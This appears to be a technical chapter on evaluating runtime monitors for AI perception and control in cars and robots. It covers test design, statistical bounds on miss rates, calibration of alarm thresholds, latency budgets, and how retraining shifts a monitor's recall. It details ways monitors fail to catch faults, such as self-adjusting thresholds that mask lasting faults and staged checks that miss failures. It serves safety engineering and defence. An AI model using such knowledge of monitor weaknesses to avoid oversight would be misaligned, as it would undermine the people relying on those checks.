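A monitor test needs to run each scenario twice, once with the monitored component failing and once with it working, because misses can occur only in the first run and false alarms only in the second. For example, a vehicle passes the stopped-car test if it stops in time, but that result may not show whether the monitor can catch failures, because if the detector found the car, there was no failure to catch.

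Everything else in the two runs should be identical, including the weather, the traffic and the random noise. Suppose a team runs the 25 pairwise tests this way and gets these invented results:

| | Alarm in the working run | No alarm in the working run |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm in the failing run | 5 | 14 |
| No alarm in the failing run | 1 | 5 |

The monitor caught 19 of 25 failures (76%) and raised false alarms in 6 of 25 working runs (24%). In five pairs, it raised the alarm in both runs, so it was probably responding to the scene, perhaps to heavy rain, rather than to the detector's failure. It distinguished failure from correct operation in only 14 of the 25 pairs.

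#### Fault injection

A good detector may handle all 25 scenarios correctly, so the team has to cause the failures through fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a fault into a system to observe the response. The EU regulation requires assessors to apply signals that imitate the effects of an internal failure in any individual unit and check how the driving system reacts. To do the same for a pedestrian or vehicle detector, engineers can intercept the list of boxes and delete the stopped car, move it to another lane, or keep sending an old list. They can also cover a camera, alter its image, or change numbers stored in the network.

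The regulation's definitions could lead a team to test too few of these scenarios. It defines a fault as an abnormal condition in hardware or software, and a failure as the result of a fault. A detector that misses a dark car while running as designed has no fault in this sense. Under the regulation, such missed detections are insufficiencies of the intended function, and assessors should check objects that are difficult to detect. A team that only disconnected cameras and cut power would test only for faults and leave out the silent errors that engineers add monitors to AI components to catch.

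The point at which the team injects a fault also has to suit the monitor. Deleting a box from the network's output is a fair test of a monitor that compares successive frames or checks the detector against a laser scanner. It is useless for a monitor like the one by Zimmermann and colleagues, which reads the detector's internal features, because those features are the same as when the detector found the car. Testing that monitor requires scenes in which the detector itself fails, for instance because the stopped car is dark or half hidden. The matching working run then cannot use an identical scene, but it can use the smallest change that lets the detector find the car.

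The tests should include both brief faults and faults that last long enough to cause a collision. If the system has a tracker like the one Salvi and colleagues describe, deleting an object's bounding box for a single frame would only test whether the monitor notices harmless errors.

#### Checking that a run tests the rule

As the request-and-grant example showed, a formal rule can hold in a run that never tests it. Yamaguchi and colleagues detect such runs with a measure called input vacuity. The engineer first marks each signal in the rule as an input or an output. If input vacuity is 0, the run tested the rule. A positive value means that the inputs alone made the rule hold, and shows how far they could change before the outputs mattered.

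An evaluator can calculate this for every run and exclude runs with a positive value from the coverage figures. The input must come from the simulator's true positions. If it came from the detector, deleting the box would also remove the input that activates the rule, and every failing run would count as irrelevant.

The team can do much of this work in simulation, but the EU regulation does not let simulation replace the physical tests of its most relevant scenarios. The team could repeat some of the stopped-car pairs on a track with a soft dummy vehicle.

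### Failures that no catalogue lists

Critics object that scenario catalogues describe known kinds of crash, mostly from human driving, and may miss failures peculiar to AI. Work by Abrecht and colleagues supports this objection. A scenario set describes objects, positions and weather, but a detector works from pixels. Two scenes that match the same concrete scenario can differ in texture or reflections, and the detector may fail on only one. The possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite, so nobody can specify them in detail. Traffic also changes. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians.

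The aircraft shadow that caused errors in TaxiNet is another example. A catalogue built from human pilots' errors would probably not have included it, because pilots recognise the shadow and ignore it.

Defenders reply that a catalogue is a minimum to be extended. The EU regulation calls its list a minimum set and requires manufacturers to generate further scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations, using both expert analysis and data. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* similarly describes the new UN rules as a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

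Automated search can extend a catalogue. The evaluator runs the stopped-car scenario in simulation, finds cases where the detector fails, and records how far the monitor's score stayed below the alarm threshold. The search then changes the light, distance or vehicle to widen that gap, and the worst cases become new concrete scenarios. Because the search selects for bad cases, evaluators can't use their number to estimate how often the monitor misses failures in ordinary driving. The search is also limited to what the simulator's designers included, so it can't find a failure involving an electric scooter if the simulator has none.

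Field data can fill some of these gaps. Abrecht and colleagues explain that the safety standard ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep looking for new risks once vehicles are in use. For monitors, the most valuable records are failures without an alarm, which are also the hardest to find because nothing marks them in the data. A team can look for them in crash reports, sudden driver interventions, and moments when a second sensor contradicted the detector. It can then turn each confirmed case into a scenario with a failing run and a working run. The team can collect some of this evidence before deployment, in shadow mode or with a safety driver, but the rarest failures may appear only after the public is exposed to them.

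## How many test cases does a claim about a monitor need?

Evaluators can estimate a monitor's miss rate only from cases where the monitored component fails, and a good component rarely fails. The number of failures in the test therefore limits what a team can claim about the miss rate, however many frames it has recorded.

*EvoEye* (2026) describes a driving monitor that detected all 25 safety violations in one test scenario. A monitor that misses 10% of violations would still detect all 25 about 7% of the time.

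### When the monitor misses nothing

If the true miss rate is p and the failures are independent, the probability of catching all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

For 25 violations, the limit is about 12% (11.3% without the approximation). To claim a miss rate under 1%, the team needs about 300 failures without a miss. If the detector fails on one frame in 1,000, collecting that many failures takes about 300,000 frames.

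*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives the same bound for driving perception. At 99.99% confidence, the 3 in the bound becomes 9.2. The paper also applies the bound to fatal accidents to estimate how much data it would take to prove directly that a system drives more safely than humans. Even under the most favourable assumptions in the paper, this would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames, which would cost over a trillion euros to label.

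Drug regulators use the 3/n rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as one age group. To support a claim that a monitor misses under 1% of failures in night rain, testers therefore need 300 failures in night rain, with none missed.

If the monitor misses even one failure, a team needs to test it on many more to support the same claim. The table shows how many failures the team needs to claim a miss rate under 1% with 95% confidence.

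| Misses | Failures needed | Frames, at one failure per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 299,000 |
| 1 | 473 | 473,000 |
| 2 | 628 | 628,000 |
| 3 | 773 | 773,000 |

The team has to choose a row before the test. If it plans for 299 failures, sees a miss and continues to 473, the monitor gets two chances to pass, and the probability of passing an inadequate monitor rises above 5%.

### When it misses some

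Suppose a monitor misses 2 of 100 failures. The textbook 95% interval, based on the normal distribution, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 100), which gives −0.7% to 4.7%. The lower end is impossible because a miss rate can't be negative, and the upper end is too low.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data. They wrote about tests of language models, but the statistics are the same for any yes-or-no outcome. With 100 cases, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For k misses in n failures, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

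( k + z²/2 ± z × √( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 ) ) / ( n + z² )

For 2 misses in 100, the interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0%, so the true miss rate could be more than three times the observed 2%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, another common choice, runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide in general, but in a safety claim a slightly wide interval does less harm than one that is too narrow.

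### Frames from the same drive

All these formulas assume that failures are independent. If a detector misses a dark parked car for 30 frames in a row, the test set gains 30 failures but little more information than a single failure would give. Gottschalk and colleagues assume, but do not claim to have measured, that a car has to travel between 1 and 10 metres before a frame adds new evidence. At 40 km/h and ten frames a second, a 10-metre spacing would mean that only about one frame in nine counts as new evidence. Even widely spaced frames from one drive share the same weather, road and camera.

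A common correction is to resample whole scenes or drives instead of frames. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* does this for RiskMonitor, which predicts whether a planned path will lead to a collision. Its 6,019 real-world test frames come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds. The team drew 150 scenes at random, allowing repeats, kept all the frames of each, and recalculated every metric. They did this 2,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Advani and colleagues' audit of driving monitors also resampled in groups.

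For one planner, RiskMonitor's precision was 63.1% at the threshold that caught half the collisions, with an interval from 40.8% to 87.9%. That figure is based on at least 300 alarms. If the alarms had been independent, the interval would have extended only about 5 points either way. About 16 independent alarms would normally give an interval as wide as the real one, although part of the width comes from the threshold shifting from draw to draw. The effective sample size shrinks even more in the same team's simulator data, where 28,025 frames come from 14 scenes.

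If failures come in equal groups, a standard formula estimates the effective sample:

effective number = n / ( 1 + (m − 1) × ρ )

Here m is the number of failures per group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With 300 failing frames from 30 drives, ten per drive, and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of failures is about 55. If the monitor missed none of the 300, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 5.5%, instead of the 1% it would be if the frames were independent.

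Resampling can't supply this limit, because if a test had no misses, every resample has a miss rate of zero. The team also can't estimate ρ when all the outcomes are the same. The cautious choice is to count each drive as one test case, which gives a limit of 3/30, or 10%. Resampling is also unreliable with few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples, even a standard error corrected for grouping was too small, while a Bayesian model that included the groups worked.

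A test also needs enough independent groups of cases. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robot-control models, had 262 failures, but they came from variants of ten basic tasks. *RESCUE* acknowledges that resampling whole runs may therefore still understate the uncertainty. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of failures in AI agents, reports how many independent groups each comparison needs, which is 103 in one case. A team could do the same calculation before collecting data.

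### Finding failures faster

A team can collect failures faster by testing more in conditions where the component often fails. This is importance sampling, and it requires a correction afterwards. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's error rate by weighting each error by how often that input occurs in operation. For a monitor, each failure gets the weight

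w = share of the condition in real driving / share of the condition in the test

and the miss rate is the total weight of the missed failures divided by the total weight of all failures.

Suppose night rain makes up 5% of driving, but the team takes half of its 100,000 test frames from night rain and half from all other conditions. The detector fails on 2% of night-rain frames and 0.1% of the others. The test then contains 1,050 failures, while a random sample of the same size would contain about 195. The table shows invented results for two monitors.

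| | Failures | Weight | Missed by monitor A | Missed by monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night rain | 1,000 | 0.1 | 200 | 20 |
| Other conditions | 50 | 1.9 | 1 | 10 |
| Miss rate without weights | | | 19.1% | 2.9% |
| Miss rate with weights | | | 11.2% | 10.8% |

In service, the two monitors would miss almost the same share of failures. Without the weights, B looks more than six times better than A, and B's developer would claim a miss rate of 3% when the best estimate is 11%.

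Importance sampling also doesn't always improve precision. For monitor A, the standard error of the miss rate falls from 2.3 percentage points with a random sample of 100,000 frames to about 1.3 with the weighted estimate. For monitor B, it rises from 2.2 to 2.8, because most of B's misses in service would occur outside night rain, and the test has only 50 failures from those conditions. The method helps when the team oversamples the conditions in which the monitor misses failures, which may differ from those in which the component fails most.

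RiskMonitor's results show how much precision can depend on the share of collisions in the test data. At the threshold where the monitor caught half the collisions, its precision was 95.0% in the simulator, where the team had deliberately made about half the samples collisions. On real recordings, where 8.1% of samples were collisions, its precision was 63.1%. Reweighting the simulator result to 8.1% collisions gives a precision of about 62%. The close match is partly luck, since the team had retrained the monitor for the simulator, but the change in the share of collisions is enough on its own to produce a drop of that size.

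Weighting works only if the team knows how likely each case was to enter the test, so it can't correct for cases found by an automated search for misses.

A miss rate measured on injected faults is probably too low if the monitor is itself a network that looks at the same image. Deleting a box from the detector's output produces a failure on a frame that was easy to interpret, while natural failures occur on hard frames, which may also be hard for the monitor. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks for the same simple image tasks with different data and designs, and the networks' errors still had a correlation of almost 0.6.

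### Choosing on the test data

Suppose a team compares 20 monitors on 100 failures, and each monitor has a true miss rate of 10%. If their misses are unrelated, the best of the 20 will, by chance, miss only about five failures on average. The team would then report a miss rate of about 5% for a monitor no better than the rest. The same happens if the team tries many thresholds or settings and reports the best result.

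*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) measured how well a choice between monitor scores holds up on new data. It compared scores for detecting an image classifier's errors under 15 kinds of corruption. In 14 of 18 comparisons, one score did better on every kind of corruption in the first set of images. On a separate set, the result held in 10 of those 14 comparisons, was undecided in 3 and reversed in one.

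To prevent this, the team can divide its data into four parts:

1. Training data, to build the monitor.
2. Selection data, to choose among designs and settings.
3. Calibration data, to set the alarm threshold.
4. Test data, to measure misses and false alarms once, with everything fixed.

If the team changes the monitor after seeing the test result, the test data has become selection data and the team needs a new test set. All frames from a drive must also stay in the same part of the data split, or nearly identical frames will appear in more than one part. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) describes a less obvious case, a failure predictor trained on the results of several image networks. Holding out one network was not enough, because the same images remained in the training data with the other networks' results. The paper therefore held out the scenes as well.

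A clean split can't remove a clue that appears throughout the data. In *RESCUE*, every failure was a run that timed out after 220 steps. Just counting the steps since the robot last made progress gave an AUROC of 0.979, but only 0.637 after correcting for run length.

### Setting a threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold so that one error rate stays below a chosen limit α. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses it to limit false alarms on a two-armed robot. With the rank formula given in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026), the steps are:

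1. Collect n runs in which the component worked and that played no part in building the monitor.
2. Record the highest monitor score in each run.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In operation, raise an alarm when the score exceeds that value.

With 199 runs and a limit of 5%, k is 190. If a new run resembles the earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so the probability that its score exceeds the threshold is 10 in 200, or 5%.

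This limits false alarms but not misses. To limit misses, the team calibrates on failures and sets the threshold near the failures' lowest scores. With 99 failures, a threshold at the lowest score gives an expected miss rate of 1%. With fewer, only a monitor that always raises an alarm could meet a 1% limit. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) checks every candidate threshold against limits on both false alarms and late or missing alarms, and sets no threshold if none passes.

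The 1% miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, so an unlucky set of 99 failures could leave a miss rate of 3%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter rule that keeps the error rate below the limit with a stated probability. To keep the miss rate under 1% with 95% confidence, the team again needs 299 failures.

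#### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The guarantee depends on future cases resembling the calibration cases, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Worn hardware, drifting sensors or a new environment can break this condition. In *RESCUE*, a threshold chosen for 5% false alarms on validation data produced 26.5% false alarms in the evaluation. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) says its guarantee holds only approximately when a robot attempts tasks absent from the calibration data.

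If the team knows how conditions will change, it can weight the calibration cases by their frequency in service, as in importance sampling. Weighting fails for conditions missing from the calibration data. If the team knows only how far the scores could move, it can add a safety margin to the threshold, as *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* does when a changed control policy alters the data.

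Another approach adjusts the threshold during operation. The threshold rises by η(1 − α) after each alarm and falls by ηα after each silent step, where η is a chosen step size. This holds the long-run alarm rate at α however the data changes. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) proves that the threshold also adapts to lasting faults. If a fault permanently raises the score by 0.5 and η is 0.05, the monitor raises only about ten extra alarms before the threshold has risen by the same amount. The alarm rate then returns to α even though the fault continues. A slowly growing fault can be even harder to notice.

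*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) keeps the threshold fixed and continuously tests whether its guarantee still holds, because a self-adjusting threshold can hide a change in the inputs. The system was a language model that gives a set of possible answers, and a miss meant the set left out the correct one. When the questions changed to computer science, the fixed threshold's miss rate reached 23.6%, against a target of 10%. A self-adjusting threshold kept the rate at 10.2%, so close to the target that an operator watching it would hardly have noticed the change.

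## What does the monitor cost to run, and does it warn in time?

A monitor with few misses and few false alarms can still fail to prevent harm if it warns too late or slows down the component it checks.

### The time budget

After a hazard comes into view, the system has to capture an image, run the monitored component, run the monitor, choose a response and carry it out, all before the harm becomes unavoidable. The response often takes most of this time. A car has to brake to a stop, and some machines can't safely stop at once. For example, a robot that is balancing or carrying a load may have to move to a safer state first (*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, 2026).

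Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when its detector misses a pedestrian. With the same brakes as in the stopped-vehicle example (a deceleration of at most 6 m/s²), the car stops 19.6 metres after the brake command.

If the pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the car can travel 5.4 metres, or 0.39 seconds, before it must brake. If the camera, detector and brake command use 0.1 seconds of that, the monitor has 0.29 seconds. Each additional tenth of a second of delay moves the stopping point 1.4 metres closer to the pedestrian.

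The table compares two invented monitors with the same false-alarm rate on 100 detector failures, each of which would lead to a crash without a monitor. The fast monitor takes 0.02 seconds and catches 80% of the failures. The slow one takes 0.4 seconds and catches 95%. Both can start on a new frame while still working on earlier ones.

| Pedestrian appears at | Failures | Time left for the monitor | Crashes prevented, fast monitor | Crashes prevented, slow monitor |
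|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 m | 10 | 0.08 s | 8 | 0 |
| 25 m | 30 | 0.29 s | 24 | 0 |
| 30 m | 40 | 0.65 s | 32 | 38 |
| 40 m | 20 | 1.37 s | 16 | 19 |
| All | 100 | | 80 | 57 |

The slow monitor catches 15 more failures than the fast one but prevents 23 fewer crashes. Its late alarms can still reduce the impact speed. When the pedestrian appears at 25 metres, the car hits them at about 15 km/h instead of 50. Which monitor prevents more crashes also depends on the car's speed. At 30 km/h, the monitor has at least 1.6 seconds in every case in the table, so the slow monitor would prevent 95 crashes and the fast one 80.

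*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that detectors with similar AUROC can differ in safety value if one raises its alarm too late for intervention to work. It measures detection latency from the start of the hazard, as judged independently of the monitor, to the first alarm the system can act on. This includes delays that timing the monitor's code alone would miss. For example, a rule that waits for three alarms in a row adds 0.2 seconds at ten frames a second.

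Average detection times can also mislead. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which describes a monitor for robots, defines detection time as the first moment the score exceeds the threshold, or infinity if it never does. Averaging only the finite times leaves out every miss, so a monitor's average can improve when it misses failures it would otherwise have caught late. The share of failures caught before the deadline avoids this problem. Chahine and colleagues used such a measure when they counted actionable alarms.

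### Measuring delay and resource use

An evaluation should measure five costs:

- Added delay is the extra time before the system can act on the component's output or on an alarm.
- Memory use should include the peak during operation and any software libraries the monitor needs.
- Processor load is the share of processor and graphics-processor time that the monitor uses.
- Energy use matters most for battery-powered machines. A drone that needs 150 watts to fly on a 50 watt-hour battery stays up for 20 minutes, and a monitor that draws 10 watts shortens this by just over a minute.
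- Interference is any slowdown or fault that the monitor and the component cause each other on shared hardware.

The slowest cases matter more than the mean delay. Suppose a monitor takes 20 milliseconds on 99% of frames and 400 on the rest. Its mean delay is only about 24 milliseconds, but at 30 frames a second it has a slow frame about every three seconds. If the slow frames show crowded streets, they are the ones most likely to contain a pedestrian. Evaluators should report a high percentile, the longest delay observed and the share of frames that exceed the deadline. The 3/n rule applies here too, so a claim that fewer than one frame in 10,000 exceeds the deadline needs about 30,000 independent frames without an overrun.

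The tests have to run on the computer the vehicle will carry, with all its other software running, and after it has warmed up, because many processors slow down when hot. Timings from different machines are hard to compare. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that check whether a driving model's stated reasoning matches its planned path, and compares their delays with the model's rate of ten plans a second, or one every 100 milliseconds. The rule-based monitor ran on one processor core. One language model ran on a data-centre graphics processor, and others ran on remote services, whose timings included network delays and queues. The language-model timings excluded preparing the evidence and the prompt, which a car would also have to do within the 100 milliseconds.

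### What practitioners report

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked on safety-critical machine learning, mainly in the automotive and telecommunications industries. One interviewee, who worked on automated driving, said that monitoring in a car "needs to be very light in its memory and compute footprint" and might need a separate device. The interviewee also worried that passing results through a second check lowers the system's rate of correct detections.

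A functional safety manager raised the problem of interference, which can arise when a safety-critical monitor shares a computer with a neural network that wasn't developed to the same safety standard. Designers then have to ensure that the network cannot corrupt the monitor's memory or disrupt its communication. An evaluator can test for interference by timing the neural network with and without the monitor, then overloading the neural network and checking that the monitor still meets its deadline. Running the monitor on a separate device removes much of the interference but adds data transfer time.

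Many interviewees also found it hard to specify what a monitor should check. Five said they had trouble defining metrics and limits, and some didn't know how a network's confidence related to its correctness. Four could see only the network's inputs and outputs, one of them because the supplier would not disclose the details. Heyn and colleagues suggest dividing the safety requirements between the network and the monitor, which might allow lighter and faster monitors.

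Ten interviews show that these problems exist but not how common they are. Two later studies are larger, but they cover fields such as finance and healthcare, so they provide less evidence about timing on a vehicle's computer. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners across many industries. In the literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), the most frequently reported challenges were tracing a problem to the responsible part of the system, and gaps in organisation and skills.

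### Forecasting violations before they happen

A monitor can warn earlier by forecasting a violation instead of waiting for signs of one. In the University of Ottawa thesis *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Sharifi (2024) tested monitors that do this without access to the network's internals. They forecast a safety metric for the next few seconds from its recent values and from conditions such as the time of day, and all but one also use the network's recent outputs. For a taxiing aircraft, the metric is the distance from the centreline minus 5 metres, so zero or more means a violation.

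Each forecast is a probability distribution, and the monitor raises an alarm if a chosen quantile reaches zero within the forecast period. The 99.5% quantile is close to the worst case, because the metric has only a 0.5% chance of exceeding it under the forecast. For one of the models tested, moving from the median to this quantile cut the average number of missed position violations from 729 to 17, but raised false alarms from 348 to 4,026.

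The aviation tests used TinyTaxiNet, a small open-source counterpart of TaxiNet, in 1,996 simulated runs. The aircraft had to stay within 5 metres of the centreline and within 5 degrees of its direction. The driving tests reused the ThirdEye study's simulator recordings of a lane-keeping network, divided into 175 episodes averaging 17.5 seconds.

Sharifi compared four forecasting networks. Three of them, Seq2Seq, MQCNN and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), produce the whole forecast at once. DeepAR predicts one step at a time, basing each step on the one before, and does not use the monitored network's outputs. The table gives recall and precision for violations within the next three seconds, at the 99.5% quantile.

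| Model | Aircraft position | Aircraft heading | Car position |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 100% / 92% | 93% / 31% | 99% / 61% |
| DeepAR | 100% / 71% | 75% / 12% | 91% / 61% |
| MQCNN | 98% / 96% | 74% / 25% | 99% / 46% |
| Seq2Seq | 97% / 97% | 56% / 26% | 96% / 51% |

TFT scored best when recall was weighted much more heavily than precision, but more than two thirds of its heading alarms were false. The position results may also overstate how well the models warn of new violations. In many runs, TinyTaxiNet followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real centreline, so the aircraft was probably already in violation when the monitor made many of its correct forecasts. A stricter test would count only forecasts made while the aircraft was still within its limits.

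The three-second period is the thesis's estimate of the minimum time a person needs to take over at 30 miles per hour. A driver who needed all three seconds would start to act just as the violation began, with no time left to steer back. An alarm can also count as correct when the violation is only one second away.

Earlier warnings were less accurate. In the aviation tests, DeepAR became the most accurate model overall when the forecast was extended from 3 to 12 seconds, but its 12-second forecasts were still less accurate than TFT's 3-second ones. DeepAR also slowed down as the forecast got longer, taking about 10 milliseconds for a 12-second forecast based on 36 seconds of history and much longer with 108 seconds. The other three models took about 2 milliseconds regardless of forecast length.

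Sharifi considers this too slow because the control or vision cycles of comparable systems last about 10 to 16 milliseconds. That is a good reason to reject DeepAR if the monitor has to block each command before the vehicle executes it. But if the monitor only has to warn a driver, a forecast that takes 20 milliseconds to compute can still arrive almost 12 seconds ahead, and accuracy matters more than speed.

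These delays are averages measured on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre graphics processor, and Sharifi acknowledges that the models still need testing on embedded hardware. The highest memory use was 700 megabytes, or 17.5% of the memory on a Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer. That figure leaves out the machine-learning libraries, and the monitored network needs memory too.

### Checking commands against the whole journey

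*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studies commands that are safe when issued but later make the mission fail. For example, a planner might skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or use too much fuel. The monitor predicts where a command would lead over the next few steps, and rejects it if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission. The fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

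They tested each method in 108 simulated drives with faulty commands.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Faults detected | Fallbacks per drive | Mean time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 | 0 ms |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 | 0.003 ms |
| Predicted driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 2.8 | 0.075 ms |
| ORCA, a collision-avoidance method | 40% | 0% | 49.6 | 9.578 ms |
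| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 | 12.237 ms |
| Predicted safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 5.4 | 0.080 ms |

The three monitors that check only driving safety scored zero because they could not have detected mission faults. The current-state monitor is a more useful comparison. It detected 41% of the faults and triggered about 30 fallbacks per drive, but the car completed no more missions than it did without a monitor. Tsai and Hariri explain that it often intervened after the mission had become much harder to complete.

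Their test of different prediction lengths shows the same problem. When the new monitor predicted one step ahead, it detected 97% of future faults, but the car completed only 52% of its missions. With four-step predictions, it detected 86% and the car completed 72%. Predicting further ahead added almost nothing. In drives without faults, the four-step version rejected 8% of acceptable commands, but this estimate is rough because the published averages suggest only six drives per setting.

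The new monitor took 0.08 milliseconds, about 150 times faster than Simplex. But the simulator apparently supplied the positions of cars and checkpoints directly, so that figure would not include the time a real car needs to find them. Faster detection would have prevented only some of the remaining failures. The fallback had been active in all 30 failed drives the study analysed, and detection was late or absent in only nine. Most of the other 21 would have needed a better fallback.

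### Cheap, costly and staged monitors

Large AI models can recognise failures that simple checks miss, such as a robot misunderstanding its task, but they are slow. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a slow diagnosis may cause the collision it was meant to prevent. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends reporting safety gain together with task success, delay, intervention frequency and recovery success.

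An evaluator can compare monitors fairly by testing them on the same component and hardware, setting their thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate, and plotting the hazard each one removes against its delay. If one monitor removes more hazard than another with less delay, the slower one is hard to justify. The plot should show the delay on frames that trigger an alarm, because a monitor's mean delay over all frames can be very different.

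Staged designs show why. A cheap check examines every frame and triggers a costly check only on suspicious ones. If the cheap check takes time c₁, the costly check takes c₂, and the cheap check flags a share f of the frames, then

mean delay = c₁ + f × c₂

delay before a confirmed alarm = c₁ + c₂

The next table returns to the pedestrian example, with the fast monitor as the check that needs less compute and the slow monitor as the one that needs more. Suppose the fast monitor flags 1% of frames and the two monitors together catch 90% of failures, with the same rate of false emergency stops as the other monitors.

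| Design | Mean delay | Delay before full braking starts | Failures caught | Crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast monitor | 20 ms | 20 ms | 80% | 80 |
| Slow monitor | 400 ms | 400 ms | 95% | 57 |
| Staged | 24 ms | 420 ms | 90% | 54 |
| Staged, with light braking after the cheap check | 24 ms | 420 ms | 90% | 81 |

Staging saves computation and energy, but it saves no time on flagged frames, because the slow check still has to run on them. In the last row, the car starts to brake lightly, at 2 m/s², as soon as the fast check flags a frame. It then stops in about 24 metres instead of 27, so it doesn't hit the pedestrians who appear at 25 metres. If the slow check finds nothing wrong, the car has slowed by about 2.5 km/h. Even this would be annoying if it happened often. At 30 frames a second, flagging 1% of frames means a flag every three seconds on average, so light braking is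 suitable only if the fast check flags far fewer frames.

The slow check also has to keep up with incoming frames. If the computer can run only one at a time, it can check one frame in twelve. When several suspicious frames arrive in a row, it should skip to the newest, because each queued frame would add another 0.4 seconds of delay.

A staged monitor, which runs a heavier check only when a lighter one raises a flag, can't catch a failure that the lighter check misses. *Physical AI* describes Sentinel, a robot monitor that combines a light statistical detector with a large vision-language model. The statistical detector flags erratic behaviour, in which successive planned actions contradict each other. The vision-language model flags a robot that acts consistently but makes no progress on its task. If Sentinel ran the large model only after the statistical detector raised a flag, it would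 miss many of these failures to progress, because consistent actions don't trigger the statistical detector.

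## Do the results still hold after the AI component is retrained?

A monitor's catch rate (its recall) depends on which failures the component produces. Retraining changes those failures, so the catch rate can change even if the monitor stays the same.

Suppose a driving controller fails in 100 of 10,000 runs. In 80 of the failures it doesn't brake for a vehicle ahead, and in 20 it doesn't brake for traffic crossing from the side. The monitor catches 95% of the failures with a vehicle ahead but only 20% of those with crossing traffic. The developer then retrains the controller, which gets much better at following other vehicles and somewhat worse at junctions.

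| Failure | Catch rate | Failures before | Uncaught before | Failures after | Uncaught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | 95% | 80 | 4 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Crossing traffic | 20% | 20 | 16 | 30 | 24 |
| All | | 100 | 20 | 38 | 24.4 |

Retraining makes the controller safer, reducing its failures from 100 to 38. But the overall catch rate drops from 80% to 36%, so uncaught failures rise from 20 to 24.4 and the vehicle becomes less safe. A team that still assumed an 80% catch rate would expect only 7.6 uncaught failures. Safety Gain also changes, because Guerin and colleagues define it for a component together with its monitor.

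### The driving study that showed the effect

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed in the CARLA simulator that this can happen. A single neural network drove the car. The monitor contained no machine learning and used a separate sensor, a laser scanner, to track objects over two successive scans and estimate their relative speed. It braked if the car was getting too close to an object.

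The team saved the controller at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and left the monitor unchanged. They tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 routes with four traffic levels and four random seeds. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The team then replayed the controller's recorded actions with the monitor running, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Without this limit, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard.

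The table compares C2 and C5, the two safest controllers when driving without the monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 / C5 | Crashes prevented, C2 / C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 / C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 / 0.29 | 76% / 57% | 0.120 / 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 / 0.32 | 73% / 54% | 0.130 / 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 / 0.51 | 75% / 60% | 0.173 / 0.204 |
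| Twice both | 0.74 / 0.55 | 74% / 60% | 0.192 / 0.220 |

At every traffic level, C5 crashed less often than C2 without the monitor but more often with it. With twice as many vehicles, C5 had 26% fewer crashes than C2 without the monitor and 18% more with it. Averaged over the four levels, the monitored car had 0.174 crashes per kilometre with C5. An evaluator who assumed the monitor would work as well as it did with C2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

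False alarms also changed, rising from 0.4% of time steps with C1 to 0.8% with C5 at the two levels with twice the vehicles.

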